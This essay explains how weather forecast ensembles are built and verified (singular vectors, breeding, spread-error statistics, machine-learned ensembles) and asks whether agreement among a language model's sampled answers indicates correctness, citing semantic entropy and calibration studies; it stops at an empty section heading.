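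Palmer replied that the two-week limit is only an average. On some days errors grow explosively well before two weeks, and a single forecast doesn't show which days those are. A model with a finer grid would not necessarily help, because it represents the instabilities that amplify errors more faithfully. Palmer cites later experiments by Wayne and Durran, who started a regional weather model with errors about 100 km across. The errors grew faster on finer grids, even when the researchers refined the grid from 2 km to 1 km.

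These experiments support Palmer's claim about error growth, but they don't show that a sharper model gives worse forecasts overall. His opponents were right that the underlying model matters. Palmer himself says the ECMWF ensemble is good partly because the centre's single forecast is good, since both use the same model and the same methods for estimating the starting state.

Halving a weather model's resolution in both horizontal directions also allows time steps twice as long, so a run needs about an eighth of the computation. A centre could therefore run about eight coarse ensemble members in the computing time of one sharp forecast. Sivillo and colleagues describe American tests in which halving the horizontal resolution made little difference to forecasts beyond about five days.

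### The storm of October 1987

Another proposal was a compromise: keep the single forecast and add an estimate of its accuracy. The Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes told ECMWF's scientific advisers around 1986 that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill". Barkmeijer and colleagues credit him with persuading the centre's leaders to act. Much of the research that followed was on how to predict whether the latest single forecast would be good or bad.

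In October 1987 a storm with hurricane-force gusts struck southern England after forecasters had failed to warn of it. The next morning a BBC presenter asked the forecaster on duty what use forecasters were if they could not predict the worst storm in centuries three hours ahead. Palmer uses the case to show what Tennekes's proposal would have left out. If a single forecast of a fairly calm day had come with a warning that it might be badly wrong, people would have known to doubt it, but not that a violent storm was possible. A reliable ensemble could have shown them the storm in some of its members. The argument is hypothetical, because nobody was running a medium-range ensemble at the time.

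Averaging the members would not have given that warning either. In an invented example, 45 of 50 members predict gusts of 50 km/h and five predict 150 km/h. The average is 60 km/h, a breezy day that no member predicts. If the ensemble's probabilities are right, though, the average has the lowest expected squared error of any single number. Its root-mean-square error is 30 km/h, compared with 31.6 for a forecast of 50 km/h and about 95 for a forecast of 150 km/h. A centre that judged its forecasts by this score alone would choose the average, which hides the risk of 150 km/h gusts. People deciding whether to close a bridge need to know that five of the 50 members predict a storm.

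### Making the members differ

The Met Office could use older analyses as alternative starting states for its monthly forecasts, but this does not work for a large medium-range ensemble. If 30 members started 12 hours apart, the oldest starting state would be more than 14 days older than the newest and useless for predicting next week.

Adding random noise to the latest analysis also failed. When Tony Hollingsworth tried it at ECMWF in 1979, the differences between the runs shrank instead of growing, so the runs stayed too similar to show how the forecast could go wrong. Most of the noise did not resemble any organised weather pattern, and the model smooths out small irregularities to keep its calculations stable.

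ECMWF solved this problem with singular vectors, which are the small changes to the starting state that grow the most over a chosen period, such as two days. Over that period, the weather model turns a small change v into Av, where A is a matrix. The squared size of Av is vᵀAᵀAv, so the starting changes that grow the most are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues.

Palmer came to this method after finding that errors in a simple model grew fastest in a wind pattern that standard analysis classed as the more stable one. The result puzzled him for weeks, and he suspected a bug. Standard analysis tests whether each pattern that keeps its shape grows or shrinks. But a combination of patterns can grow for a while even if every one of them shrinks. Suppose two patterns are almost identical, and one shrinks to 90% of its size each day and the other to 30%. Their difference starts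 at a tenth of the size of either, because they nearly cancel. After a day, the second pattern has shrunk too much to cancel the first, and the difference is six times as large. Singular vectors capture this temporary growth. They typically start at small scales, where observations are sparse, and within two days reach the size of ordinary weather systems, so the model's smoothing doesn't remove them.

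Computing singular vectors requires an adjoint, a version of the forecast model that traces small changes backwards in time. ECMWF was developing one for another purpose, and Palmer writes that no other operational centre had one. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) used a method called breeding, which needs less computing. Forecasters add a small random change to the starting state, run the model with and without it, and take the difference between the two runs. They scale the difference back down to the original size of the change, add it to the next analysis and repeat the cycle. Changes that shrink disappear, so after several cycles mostly growing ones remain. NCEP describes seven such cycles running side by side. Adding each result to the analysis and subtracting it from the analysis gives 14 starting states.

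Toth and Kalnay (1995), who developed breeding, argued that it was simpler, took far less computation and was more realistic. They reasoned that today's analysis probably contains errors that have kept growing through many cycles, and is less likely to contain those that would grow fastest over the next two days. Palmer objected that breeding shrinks a difference equally at all scales, whereas real observations correct large-scale errors well and leave the smallest ones almost untouched.

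Some evidence favours singular vectors, at least at ECMWF. In 2017 the members of the ECMWF ensemble differed from one another by about as much as the forecasts erred, while those of the American and British ensembles, which did not use singular vectors, differed too little. Palmer concedes that this comparison doesn't prove singular vectors were responsible, because the systems differed in other ways. A more convincing test removed singular vectors from the ECMWF ensemble, which left its members much too similar.

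The early ECMWF ensembles varied only the starting state, and their members were too alike by day 3 in the tropics and day 7 elsewhere. Larger initial changes would have made the members differ enough by day 7, but too much in the first days. The ensembles also needed to include uncertainty about the model itself. Clouds, thunderstorms and turbulence are smaller than the model's grid cells, so the model estimates their combined effect with approximate formulas.

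The Canadian weather service was the first to represent this uncertainty, in 1995, by giving the members different values for some of the numbers in these formulas. Palmer thought this too cautious because the formulas themselves could be wrong. His colleague Martin Miller worried that changing one process alone would upset its balance with the others. Together they developed a scheme that multiplies the total effect of all these processes by a random factor:

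new effect = (1 + r) × calculated effect

The random number r varies during the forecast. With r = 0.2, for example, the heating and drying from clouds, radiation and turbulence all become 20% stronger. ECMWF introduced the scheme in the late 1990s. Palmer reports that a refined version from 2009 extended the range of useful probability forecasts in the tropics by about four days.

### Winning over the users

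Barkmeijer and colleagues date ECMWF's first operational ensemble to 24 November 1992, though other accounts date it to December. The American centre started its own on 7 December. ECMWF ran its ensemble only three times a week until May 1994, when it began daily runs. The ensemble had 33 members, with grid points about 210 km apart. By 2022, according to ECMWF, the spacing was 18 km, and the range of useful forecasts had grown by about a day and a half per decade.

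Many forecasters ignored the ensemble at first. Palmer's boss told the centre's member states to "use it or lose it", and Palmer did not feel confident about its future until 2014. Robert Mureau, another member of the original team, recalls a Dutch forecaster who said after an ECMWF training course that he no longer dared to make a forecast. He went home and forecast as before, because his daily routine required him to fill in tables with single numbers. When asked in 2012 whether people wanted probability forecasts, Mureau said firmly that they did not, although he thought they should.

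The best argument for forecasting probabilities is that people with different costs should act at different probabilities, which a single forecast of "storm" or "no storm" doesn't provide. If protecting against an event costs C, and failing to protect causes a loss L when it happens, protection is worthwhile on average when the probability of the event is greater than C/L. Someone who can spend €1,000 to avoid a €20,000 loss should act at any probability above 5%, while someone who must spend €15,000 to avoid the same loss should act only above 75%.

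Mureau's company applied this reasoning for the Dutch railways, warning them whenever the chance of more than 3 cm of snow reached 10%. The railways accepted that most warnings at that threshold are false alarms. In December 2012 they reduced the timetable on a day that brought only light snow. They would rather make passengers wait half an hour for a train than risk stranding them for much of the day.

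Buizza reports that this kind of cost calculation has consistently favoured ECMWF's ensemble over its sharper single forecast. The ensemble's forecasts also change less from one day to the next, which helps people plan ahead.

The argument is not completely over. Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble forecasting*, argue on geometric grounds that users would do better with a single unperturbed forecast, even though Toth helped invent breeding. The best analysis differs from the real atmosphere by some unknown error. In one dimension, a random change to the analysis has an even chance of pointing towards the truth, but in a space with very many dimensions it is almost certainly at right angles to the error. If the change is as large as the error, the new starting state is about 1.4 times as far from the truth as the original, by Pythagoras's theorem. Almost every ensemble member therefore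 starts out worse than the unperturbed forecast.

In a three-month experiment with the American ensemble, Feng and colleagues found that members were less accurate than the unperturbed forecast until the medium range. They calculate that all products derived from the ensemble lose the equivalent of 18 hours of forecast information. They suggest producing probabilities with much less computation by taking one good forecast and adding the errors that similar forecasts made in the past.

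Feng and colleagues' case is strong for average accuracy over the first few days, but they also cite contrary evidence at longer range. In a 2003 comparison by Roulston and Smith, probabilities from an ensemble scored much better three to ten days ahead than probabilities from a sharper single forecast, after similar statistical corrections to both. Past errors are also a poor guide to a storm like the one in 1987, because an archive contains few comparable cases. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, adding past errors generally produces weather maps that are not physically consistent. Such maps are of little use to a flood forecaster who needs to follow one plausible storm across a river basin for several days.

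### Ensembles from machine learning

Machine learning has greatly reduced the computation needed to produce an ensemble. Machine learning models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, instead of solving physical equations. Early versions were trained to minimise squared error, so they had the same problem as the 60 km/h forecast, and their predictions blurred a few days ahead. Developers train newer models to produce many distinct forecasts.

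GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2024, builds each forecast in 12-hour steps. At each step it gradually refines random noise into a possible next state of the weather, based on the two previous states. Different noise produces a different member of the ensemble. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained GenCast on weather up to 2018 and compared it with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2019. GenCast did better on 97.2% of the 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time they scored. One 15-day forecast took about eight minutes on a single specialised chip.

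Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which compares a whole ensemble with what happened:

CRPS = (average distance between members and the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between pairs of members)

Lower scores are better, and a single forecast's score is the size of its error. In the example where five of the 50 members forecast a storm, if a storm occurs one time in ten, the ensemble scores 9 on average. Always forecasting 50 km/h scores 10, and always forecasting the 60 km/h average scores 18, even though that average is the best single forecast by squared error.

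ECMWF put a machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on July 1, 2025. It trained the network to minimise a version of the CRPS directly, and fed in random noise to make the ensemble members differ. ECMWF reported improvements of up to 20% over its physics-based ensemble on measures such as surface temperature. It also reported that AIFS ENS produces forecasts more than ten times as fast and uses about a thousandth of the energy. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which makes a forecast in under a minute on one chip. WeatherNext 2 beat Google's previous system on 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable and lead time.

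These systems still depend on the older ones, because they learn mostly from past analyses that a physics-based model helped to produce and need a fresh analysis to start each forecast. But the computing power needed for extra members, which was central to the dispute at ECMWF, is now a much weaker reason for issuing only one forecast.

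## When spread within a forecast ensemble predicts its error

Forecasters use the spread of an ensemble to estimate how wrong a forecast may be. They trust the forecast more when all the members predict about the same temperature than when the members differ by ten degrees. Meteorologists have been able to check this idea against the real weather every day for more than thirty years, which matters when deciding whether to treat a language model's answers the same way.

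The idea that spread predicts error combines two claims that need separate tests. One is that the average spread equals the average error over many forecasts. The other is that each day's spread predicts the size of that day's error. Suppose typical errors are 1 degree in settled weather and 2.65 degrees in unsettled weather, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The root-mean-square error is then 2 degrees. An ensemble with a spread of 2 degrees every day matches this overall error but doesn't show which days are likely to have larger errors.

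### Spread and error on average

The test of average spread starts from an ideal case in which the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble. Statisticians call the members and the truth exchangeable if swapping any two of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. All of them then have the same mean and the same variance V, and any two have the same covariance C, which measures how far they rise and fall together. For n members, the expected values are:

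ensemble variance = V − C
squared error of the mean = [V + (n − 1)C]/n + V − 2C = (n + 1)/n × (V − C)

The terms in the second line are the variance of the ensemble mean, the variance of the truth and twice their covariance. The expected squared error is therefore (n + 1)/n times the expected ensemble variance. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) use this form in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*. With 50 members and a spread of 2.0 degrees, the expected error is 2.0 × √(51/50), or about 2.02 degrees. With five members and the same spread, it is about 2.19 degrees. Leutbecher recommends this correction for ensembles of about 20 members or fewer in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*.

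An ensemble is under-dispersive if its spread is smaller than its error and over-dispersive if its spread is larger. The American and British ensembles in Palmer's 2017 comparison were under-dispersive. ECMWF's ensemble did well in that comparison, but Leutbecher describes an earlier one, from May and June 2002, in which the Canadian, American and ECMWF ensembles all had too much spread at first and too little later. ECMWF later revised its model, which made the members diverge faster on their own. It could then make the initial changes 30% smaller, which removed the excess spread in the first days.

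A constant bias can look like under-dispersion. If every member of the 50-member ensemble is also 1 degree too warm, the error rises from 2.02 to 2.25 degrees while the spread stays at 2.0. Making the members differ more would hide the bias without correcting it, so forecasters should remove the bias before comparing spread with error.

The rank histogram is a more detailed check. Sorting fifty members from coldest to warmest leaves 51 slots for the real temperature: one below the coldest, 49 between neighbours and one above the warmest. Forecasters count how often the real temperature falls into each slot. If the members are exchangeable with the truth, every slot is equally likely and the histogram is flat. Even then, the real temperature falls outside the ensemble in 2 out of 51 forecasts, or about 4%.

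If an ensemble has too little spread, its rank histogram is U-shaped, because the truth falls outside the ensemble's range too often. With nine members drawn from a normal distribution, the truth should fall outside that range in 20% of forecasts. If the spread is half what it should be, this rises to 48%. Too much spread produces a dome-shaped histogram, and a bias produces a sloped one.

A reliability diagram tests stated probabilities directly by plotting how often an event, such as more than 10 mm of rain, occurred against its forecast probability. When 30% of the members predict such rain, it should occur about 30% of the time, so the points of a reliable forecast lie on the diagonal. Small ensembles can miss the diagonal even if their members are exchangeable with the truth. For example, if the chance of rain is 50% every day and an ensemble has four independent members, all four predict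 rain on one day in 16. The forecast probability on those days is 100%, but it rains on only half of them.

Reliability alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as each day's forecast will be perfectly reliable on average. Leutbecher therefore also asks for resolution, meaning that different forecasts are followed by different weather.

### Sorting forecasts by their spread

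Forecasters can test whether the spread on a given day predicts the forecast's error by sorting past forecasts into groups by spread and checking each group separately. *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles* (Grimit, 2004) defines the relationship between spread and error as perfect if the ensemble variance equals the error variance in every group.

Leutbecher ran this test on four ensembles for the winter of 2008/09, using 20 groups of equal size. One day ahead, the Canadian ensemble's spread predicted its error best. In the ECMWF, American and British ensembles, errors were smaller than the spread when the spread was large and larger than the spread when it was small, so the spread exaggerated the differences between days. All three improved by the second day, and in an earlier winter ECMWF's ensemble had been close to ideal five days ahead. A good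 estimate of error does not guarantee a small error, though. The mean of the Canadian ensemble had the largest error of the four, and ECMWF's ensemble gave the best probability forecasts overall.

### Houtekamer's limit

Many studies have used a simpler test, the correlation between the ensemble's spread and the absolute error of its mean. The correlations look disappointingly low, but in 1993 the meteorologist P. L. Houtekamer showed that they would be low even for a perfect ensemble.

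Suppose an ensemble is so large that sampling noise doesn't matter. If the truth follows the same normal distribution as the members, the error on any day is s × z, where s is that day's spread and z is a standard normal random number that doesn't depend on s. The average size of z, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average of z² is 1. Writing E for an average over days:

covariance of spread and absolute error = √(2/π) × Var(s)
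variance of absolute error = E[s²] − (2/π) × (E[s])²

Dividing the square of the covariance by the two variances gives the squared correlation:

correlation² = (2/π)(1 − g) / (1 − (2/π)g), where g = (E[s])² / E[s²]

If the spread never changes, g is 1 and the correlation is zero. Houtekamer assumed that the logarithm of the spread varies from day to day like a normal variable with standard deviation b. Then g equals exp(−b²), and:

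correlation² = (2/π)(1 − exp(−b²)) / (1 − (2/π)exp(−b²))

At b = 0.5, about two thirds of days have a spread between 0.61 and 1.65 times the typical value, and the correlation between spread and error is about 0.53. However much the spread varies, this correlation can't exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, put b between 0.3 and 0.5 for real ensembles, which allows correlations of 0.36 to 0.53. They report that observed correlations are generally below 0.6 or 0.7, and that studies can get higher values by keeping only the days with extreme spread.

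The limit is low because z is random. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Spread skill correlation* explains that spread estimates the expected error, not the error in an individual case. The ensemble mean may be almost exactly right even on a day with a large spread.

Spread can give a useful warning even when its correlation with error is low. In a perfect ensemble with a typical spread of 2 degrees and b = 0.5, the chance of an error above 4 degrees is below 1 in 10,000 on a day when the spread is 1 degree, about 5% when it is 2 degrees, and 32% when it is 4 degrees. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, conclude from similar statistical reasoning that spread is most useful when it is very large or very small for the location. On days with ordinary spread, a record of past errors gives nearly the same information.

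Extreme days are rare, however. In this example, the spread reaches 4 degrees on about one day in 12, or seven or eight days in a 90-day winter. Whitaker and Loughe discuss how large a sample forecasters need to decide what counts as extreme at one location.

They also found that in the American ensemble, the strength of the relationship varies by location, depending on how much the spread changes from day to day. Two winters of forecasts were too few to explain why. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes how its researchers then ran a much simpler model of the atmosphere over 21 winters. The spread of three-day forecasts varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic, where slow changes in the jet streams alter how fast errors grow.

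### What a perfect ensemble would have scored

Since a perfect ensemble may score 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another, the correlation is hard to interpret by itself. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, propose dividing the observed correlation by what a perfect ensemble would achieve, after subtracting a baseline from both:

score = (r_forecast − r_baseline) / (r_perfect − r_baseline)

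The perfect value is the correlation between spread and error when one ensemble member, picked at random, is treated as the real weather. For ECMWF rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra river basin, one to ten days ahead, the real correlations were between 0.33 and 0.41, while the perfect ones were between 0.49 and 0.68. Measured from a baseline of zero, the real correlations were between about half and three quarters of the perfect ones.

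The limit also depends on the choice of measure. If forecasters correlate the ensemble variance with the squared error, the highest possible correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58, instead of 0.80. At b = 0.5, the same perfect forecasts score 0.49 by this measure and 0.53 by the other.

Spread can be judged against a baseline that already predicts some of the error. Heavy rain is harder to predict than light rain, so a statistical formula can estimate the error from the predicted amount alone. In the Brahmaputra test, this formula produced higher correlations than the ensemble. When Hopson and colleagues grouped the forecasts by spread, the formula did slightly better at short range and slightly worse at long range. Any claim that an ensemble predicts its own errors should include this comparison, because the formula needs far less computing.

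*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) turns these points into two questions: whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble, and whether that variation matches real differences in expected error. An ensemble can do well on one and poorly on the other. In the paper's tests on temperatures in the western United States and the flow of the Brahmaputra, statistical correction could make the spread as reliable as that of a perfect ensemble, but some of the information in the spread's day-to-day changes was lost.

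Spread is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. For normally distributed members, the standard error of the estimate is about 24% with ten members and 10% with 50. If the true spread varies with b = 0.3, much of the apparent variation in a ten-member ensemble is noise. Rupp and colleagues, in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, examined this problem in ECMWF forecasts several weeks ahead by measuring how steeply errors rise with spread. With 50 members, the slope was about 0.6 or more in northern Europe and parts of the Pacific. Over eastern Canada there was little or no relationship even with 100 members. They attribute this to a lack of slow changes there that would make some periods more predictable than others. Averaging over time made ten members about as informative as a larger ensemble.

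Leutbecher estimated how much the daily changes in spread improve a forecast. He compared ECMWF's ensemble with two alternatives, both of which used a bell curve of fixed width, based on past errors. The first centred the curve on a single unperturbed forecast, and the second centred it on the ensemble mean. For winds about 1.5 km up, five days ahead, the full ensemble scored as well on the CRPS as the first alternative would with 21 hours less lead time. Its advantage over the second was only 4 hours. So most of the gain over the single forecast came from averaging the members, and relatively little from knowing which days were uncertain.

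Leutbecher calculated that even perfect changes in spread would have gained only about 3 to 5 hours on this score. They help more on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a forecast that gave a low probability to what happened. On that score, the full ensemble was 11 hours better at day five than the fixed curve around the ensemble mean, but no better at day two.

### Spread for yes-or-no decisions

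Variance suits someone whose losses grow steadily with the size of the error, but it can mislead someone who only needs to know which category the weather will fall into. Suppose forecasters divide temperatures into ten categories. In one 50-member forecast, 45 members fall into category 5 and five into category 10. In another, 25 fall into category 5 and 25 into category 6. Measured in categories, the variance is 2.25 for the first forecast and 0.25 for the second, so the second looks more certain. But someone who must name a single category has much better odds with the first.

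Grimit and Mass tested two measures that take this into account. Modal frequency is the share of members in the category with the most members, which is 0.9 in the first forecast and 0.5 in the second. Entropy is the sum of −f × log₂ f over all categories, where f is the share of members in each. It is zero if all members agree and highest if they are spread evenly. The first forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the second has 1 bit.

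They simulated 10,000 forecasts by a perfect 50-member ensemble with b = 0.5. For each measure, they grouped the forecasts by its value and used the past errors in each group to predict new errors. The table gives the improvement over using all past errors without grouping. The last column concerns whether the truth fell into the category the ensemble indicated.

| Method | Predicting the size of the error | Predicting the right category |
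|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble distribution | 6.0% | 16.4% |
| Grouped by variance | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Grouped by entropy | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| Grouped by modal frequency | 1.2% | 10.3% |

Of variance, entropy and modal frequency, variance is the best at predicting the size of the error and the worst at predicting the category, so the best choice depends on the decision. With a perfect ensemble, using every member's forecast beats any single summary of spread, but real ensembles are imperfect. In 361 real forecasts of wind and temperature near the ground, Grimit found that past errors grouped by spread gave better predictions than the ensemble's own probabilities, which were biased and badly calibrated. Entropy and modal frequency work poorly in small ensembles because they can take only a few values.

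### When a matching spread hides a fault

A reliable ensemble's average spread must match its average error, but Dirkson and Buehner show how an unreliable ensemble can also pass this test and produce a flat rank histogram.

Exchangeability requires the members and the truth to have equal means and equal variances over a season, and requires a member to vary with the truth as closely as it varies with another member. The test of average spread combines these three requirements into one number:

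(n + 1)/n × ensemble variance − squared error = −(difference in means)² + (difference in variances) − 2 × (difference in covariances)

The last difference is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. The left-hand side is zero for a perfect ensemble, but also for a flawed one whose terms on the right-hand side cancel.

In one of their simulations, the members vary too much. To put this in degrees, suppose real temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 around the seasonal normal and each member has one of 10. With the covariances they chose, the spread and the error are both about 4.2 degrees. But when the ensemble mean is 10 degrees above or below normal, the real temperature averages only 5.4 degrees from normal in the same direction, which puts it on the side of the ensemble nearer to normal. When the ensemble mean is normal, the real temperature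 is within about 0.75 degrees of it on most days, much closer than a typical member is. Over the whole season, the days when the real temperature is near an edge of the ensemble offset the days when it is near the middle, so the histogram is flat.

This ensemble is a poor basis for heat warnings because, on average, it gives a probability of 21% to temperatures that actually occur 5% of the time. A reliability diagram shows the fault, and so does a rank histogram restricted to days with an unusual ensemble mean.

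Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in Canada's operational ensemble, in five-day summer temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States. The members varied too much from day to day. Yet once the average bias was removed, the usual comparison of spread and error showed no problem and the rank histogram was nearly flat, even though the ensemble still predicted extreme warmth too often. This result covers one region over two months, so it shows that the problem can occur in practice but not how common it is.

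Forecasters who rely on the usual tests can also choose the wrong remedy. In another simulation, the members again vary twice as much as the real weather, but this time the spread is smaller than the error. The right remedy is to halve each member's departure from normal, which reduces the spread further, whereas the standard response is to add random noise to the members. The figures below are for a large ensemble, again with a standard deviation of 5 degrees for the real weather.

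| Ensemble | Standard deviation of each member | Spread | Error | Correlation between members | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| With added noise | 10.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| With departures halved | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both changes make the spread equal the error, but only halving the departures makes the ensemble reliable. Halving them also cuts the error by more than two thirds.

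Dirkson and Buehner propose replacing the single comparison with three statistics for each location and lead time: the difference in means, the difference in variances, and the correlation between members minus the correlation between members and the truth. Forecasters check each statistic separately, so the faults can't cancel each other out. In the table, the variance statistic shows the problem in the original ensemble and shows that added noise makes it worse.

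If the members and the truth follow a joint normal distribution, the three statistics are enough to establish reliability. Rainfall and other skewed quantities need further checks. A joint normal distribution also implies the same expected spread every day, so an ensemble can pass all three tests even if its spread doesn't distinguish predictable days from unpredictable ones. Forecasters who want to use spread to tell these days apart still have to sort their forecasts by spread and compare the errors in each group.

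## What agreement among a model's answers shows

Language models differ from weather models in ways that affect what agreement among samples shows. Yet people who work with language models often read a set of samples the way a weather forecaster reads an ensemble of forecasts. They trust an answer if all ten samples give it, and treat it as a guess if the samples disagree.

### Matching the parts

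| Weather ensemble | Language model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state, which nobody knows exactly | The prompt, which the user knows exactly | Poorly |
| Random terms in the model's physics | The random draw of each token | In mechanism but not in purpose |
| A member | A sample | Well |
| The ensemble mean | The most common answer | Fairly well |
| The weather that follows | The correct answer | Only for questions that have one |

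A forecasting centre varies the starting state because it does not know that state exactly, but a model's prompt is known exactly. A reworded prompt may be worth studying, but it is a different input, not a second estimate of the same one.

The random terms in a weather model represent the model's own errors, so forecasters can adjust their size until the spread of forecasts matches the forecast error. Random token sampling in a language model doesn't represent any error, and raising the temperature only widens the spread of answers.

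The most important difference is that a weather ensemble estimates the behaviour of something outside the computer, whereas samples from a language model are draws from the system being studied. When 10 of an agent's 1,000 samples bypass a restriction, the only errors in the estimated rate of 1% for that prompt come from chance in the sampling and mistakes by the judge. When five of 50 ensemble members predict a storm, the chance of a storm is 10% only if the ensemble is reliable.

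This advantage disappears when the question is about the world. Suppose someone asks a model which protein a drug acts on. The samples show how often the model names each protein, but their spread need not reflect the chance that an answer is wrong. If most of a model's training text repeats a misconception, the model can predict text very well and still give the same false answer every time.

### Counting answers by meaning

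The simplest measure is majority agreement, the share of samples with the most common answer. If a model chooses option B in seven of ten samples, the majority agreement is 0.7. Many developers sample a question repeatedly and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

Counting is harder when the answers are sentences, because two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring spread over meanings. Their *Nature* paper made the method widely known, though Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar had published an earlier version in 2023. A program samples several answers and then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes that judgement. The semantic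 entropy is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here P(c) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. If a company hides the token probabilities, the share of sampled answers with meaning c can replace P(c), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

One of their examples asks for the target of the drug Sotorasib. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered KRAS G12D. Suppose ten samples all have different wording, and seven mean G12C, two mean G12D and one names another protein. With logarithms to base 2:

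SE = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

Without grouping by meaning, ten different texts would give an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples, even though most mean the same thing. When the answers are grouped, ten with the same meaning give zero. Entropy also distinguishes some cases that majority agreement doesn't. A split of 7 and 3 gives 0.88 bits, and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 gives 1.36 bits, though the agreement is 0.7 in both.

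The result depends on how finely the program groups the answers. In one case it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups, so a model that was consistent about the year appeared uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact texts and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true.

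Later tests by Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, also found a useful signal in the similarity in meaning between five samples from a small Llama model. It had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on two sets of questions. The probability of a single answer did better, at about 0.84 on both, and needed no extra samples. This comparison is rough because the model's accuracy also differed between the runs.

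"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" acknowledges that the method targets only wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. A wrong answer that stays the same from sample to sample has low entropy, just like a well-known fact.

### How often high agreement is right

If a language model's samples were calibrated like a good weather ensemble, an answer given by 90% of them would be right 90% of the time.

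In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this with 265,000 samples. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put questions to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science problems, and from the AIME mathematics competition. The table shows the GPQA results when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. The figures for the mini and full models cover the same questions.

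| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer correct | Results with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

If the full model's samples had been reliable in the forecaster's sense, its majority answers would have been right 89% of the time, but they were right 48% of the time. A forecaster would call this ensemble severely under-dispersive. The model with the highest agreement was no more accurate than the others.

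Ding also reports rank correlations between agreement and correctness, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models, prompts and benchmarks. These look weak, but Houtekamer's point about weather ensembles applies here too, since even a perfect ensemble would score well below 1. Suppose agreement C were exactly the probability that the majority answer is right. The covariance between C and a result of 0 or 1 would then equal the variance of C, so with m as the average agreement:

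correlation = SD(C) / √(m(1 − m))

If agreement averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation would be only 0.5. Ding's rank correlations follow a slightly different formula, but a value of 0.5 could still come from a nearly perfect signal. The same effect does not explain the gap between 89% and 48%.

The data have three weaknesses: the participants wrote their own prompts, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and some GPQA questions seem to have the wrong answer in the answer key. Ding therefore repeated part of the test with fixed versions and one prompt. On 48 questions, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the mini model, 0.89 against 0.82, with identical accuracy. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind today's best models, but a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave a similar result, with an average agreement of 0.94 and a majority answer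 that was right 58% of the time.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all orders on only 56% of questions, and the mini model on 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Fifty samples with one fixed order can't reveal this, because the order affects every sample in the same way. Varying an irrelevant detail of the prompt can therefore expose uncertainty that repeated sampling misses.

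Voting among a model's sampled answers can be less accurate than taking a single sample. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and one wrong answer has 0.45. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but the most common answer among many samples is almost never right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models and found that voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second.

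Agreement is more useful for saving computation. In a simulation on the existing samples, Ding stopped sampling answers to each question once a consensus appeared. This used 60% fewer samples and gave the same error rate as using all 50. It reduced sampling whether the final answer was right or wrong.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

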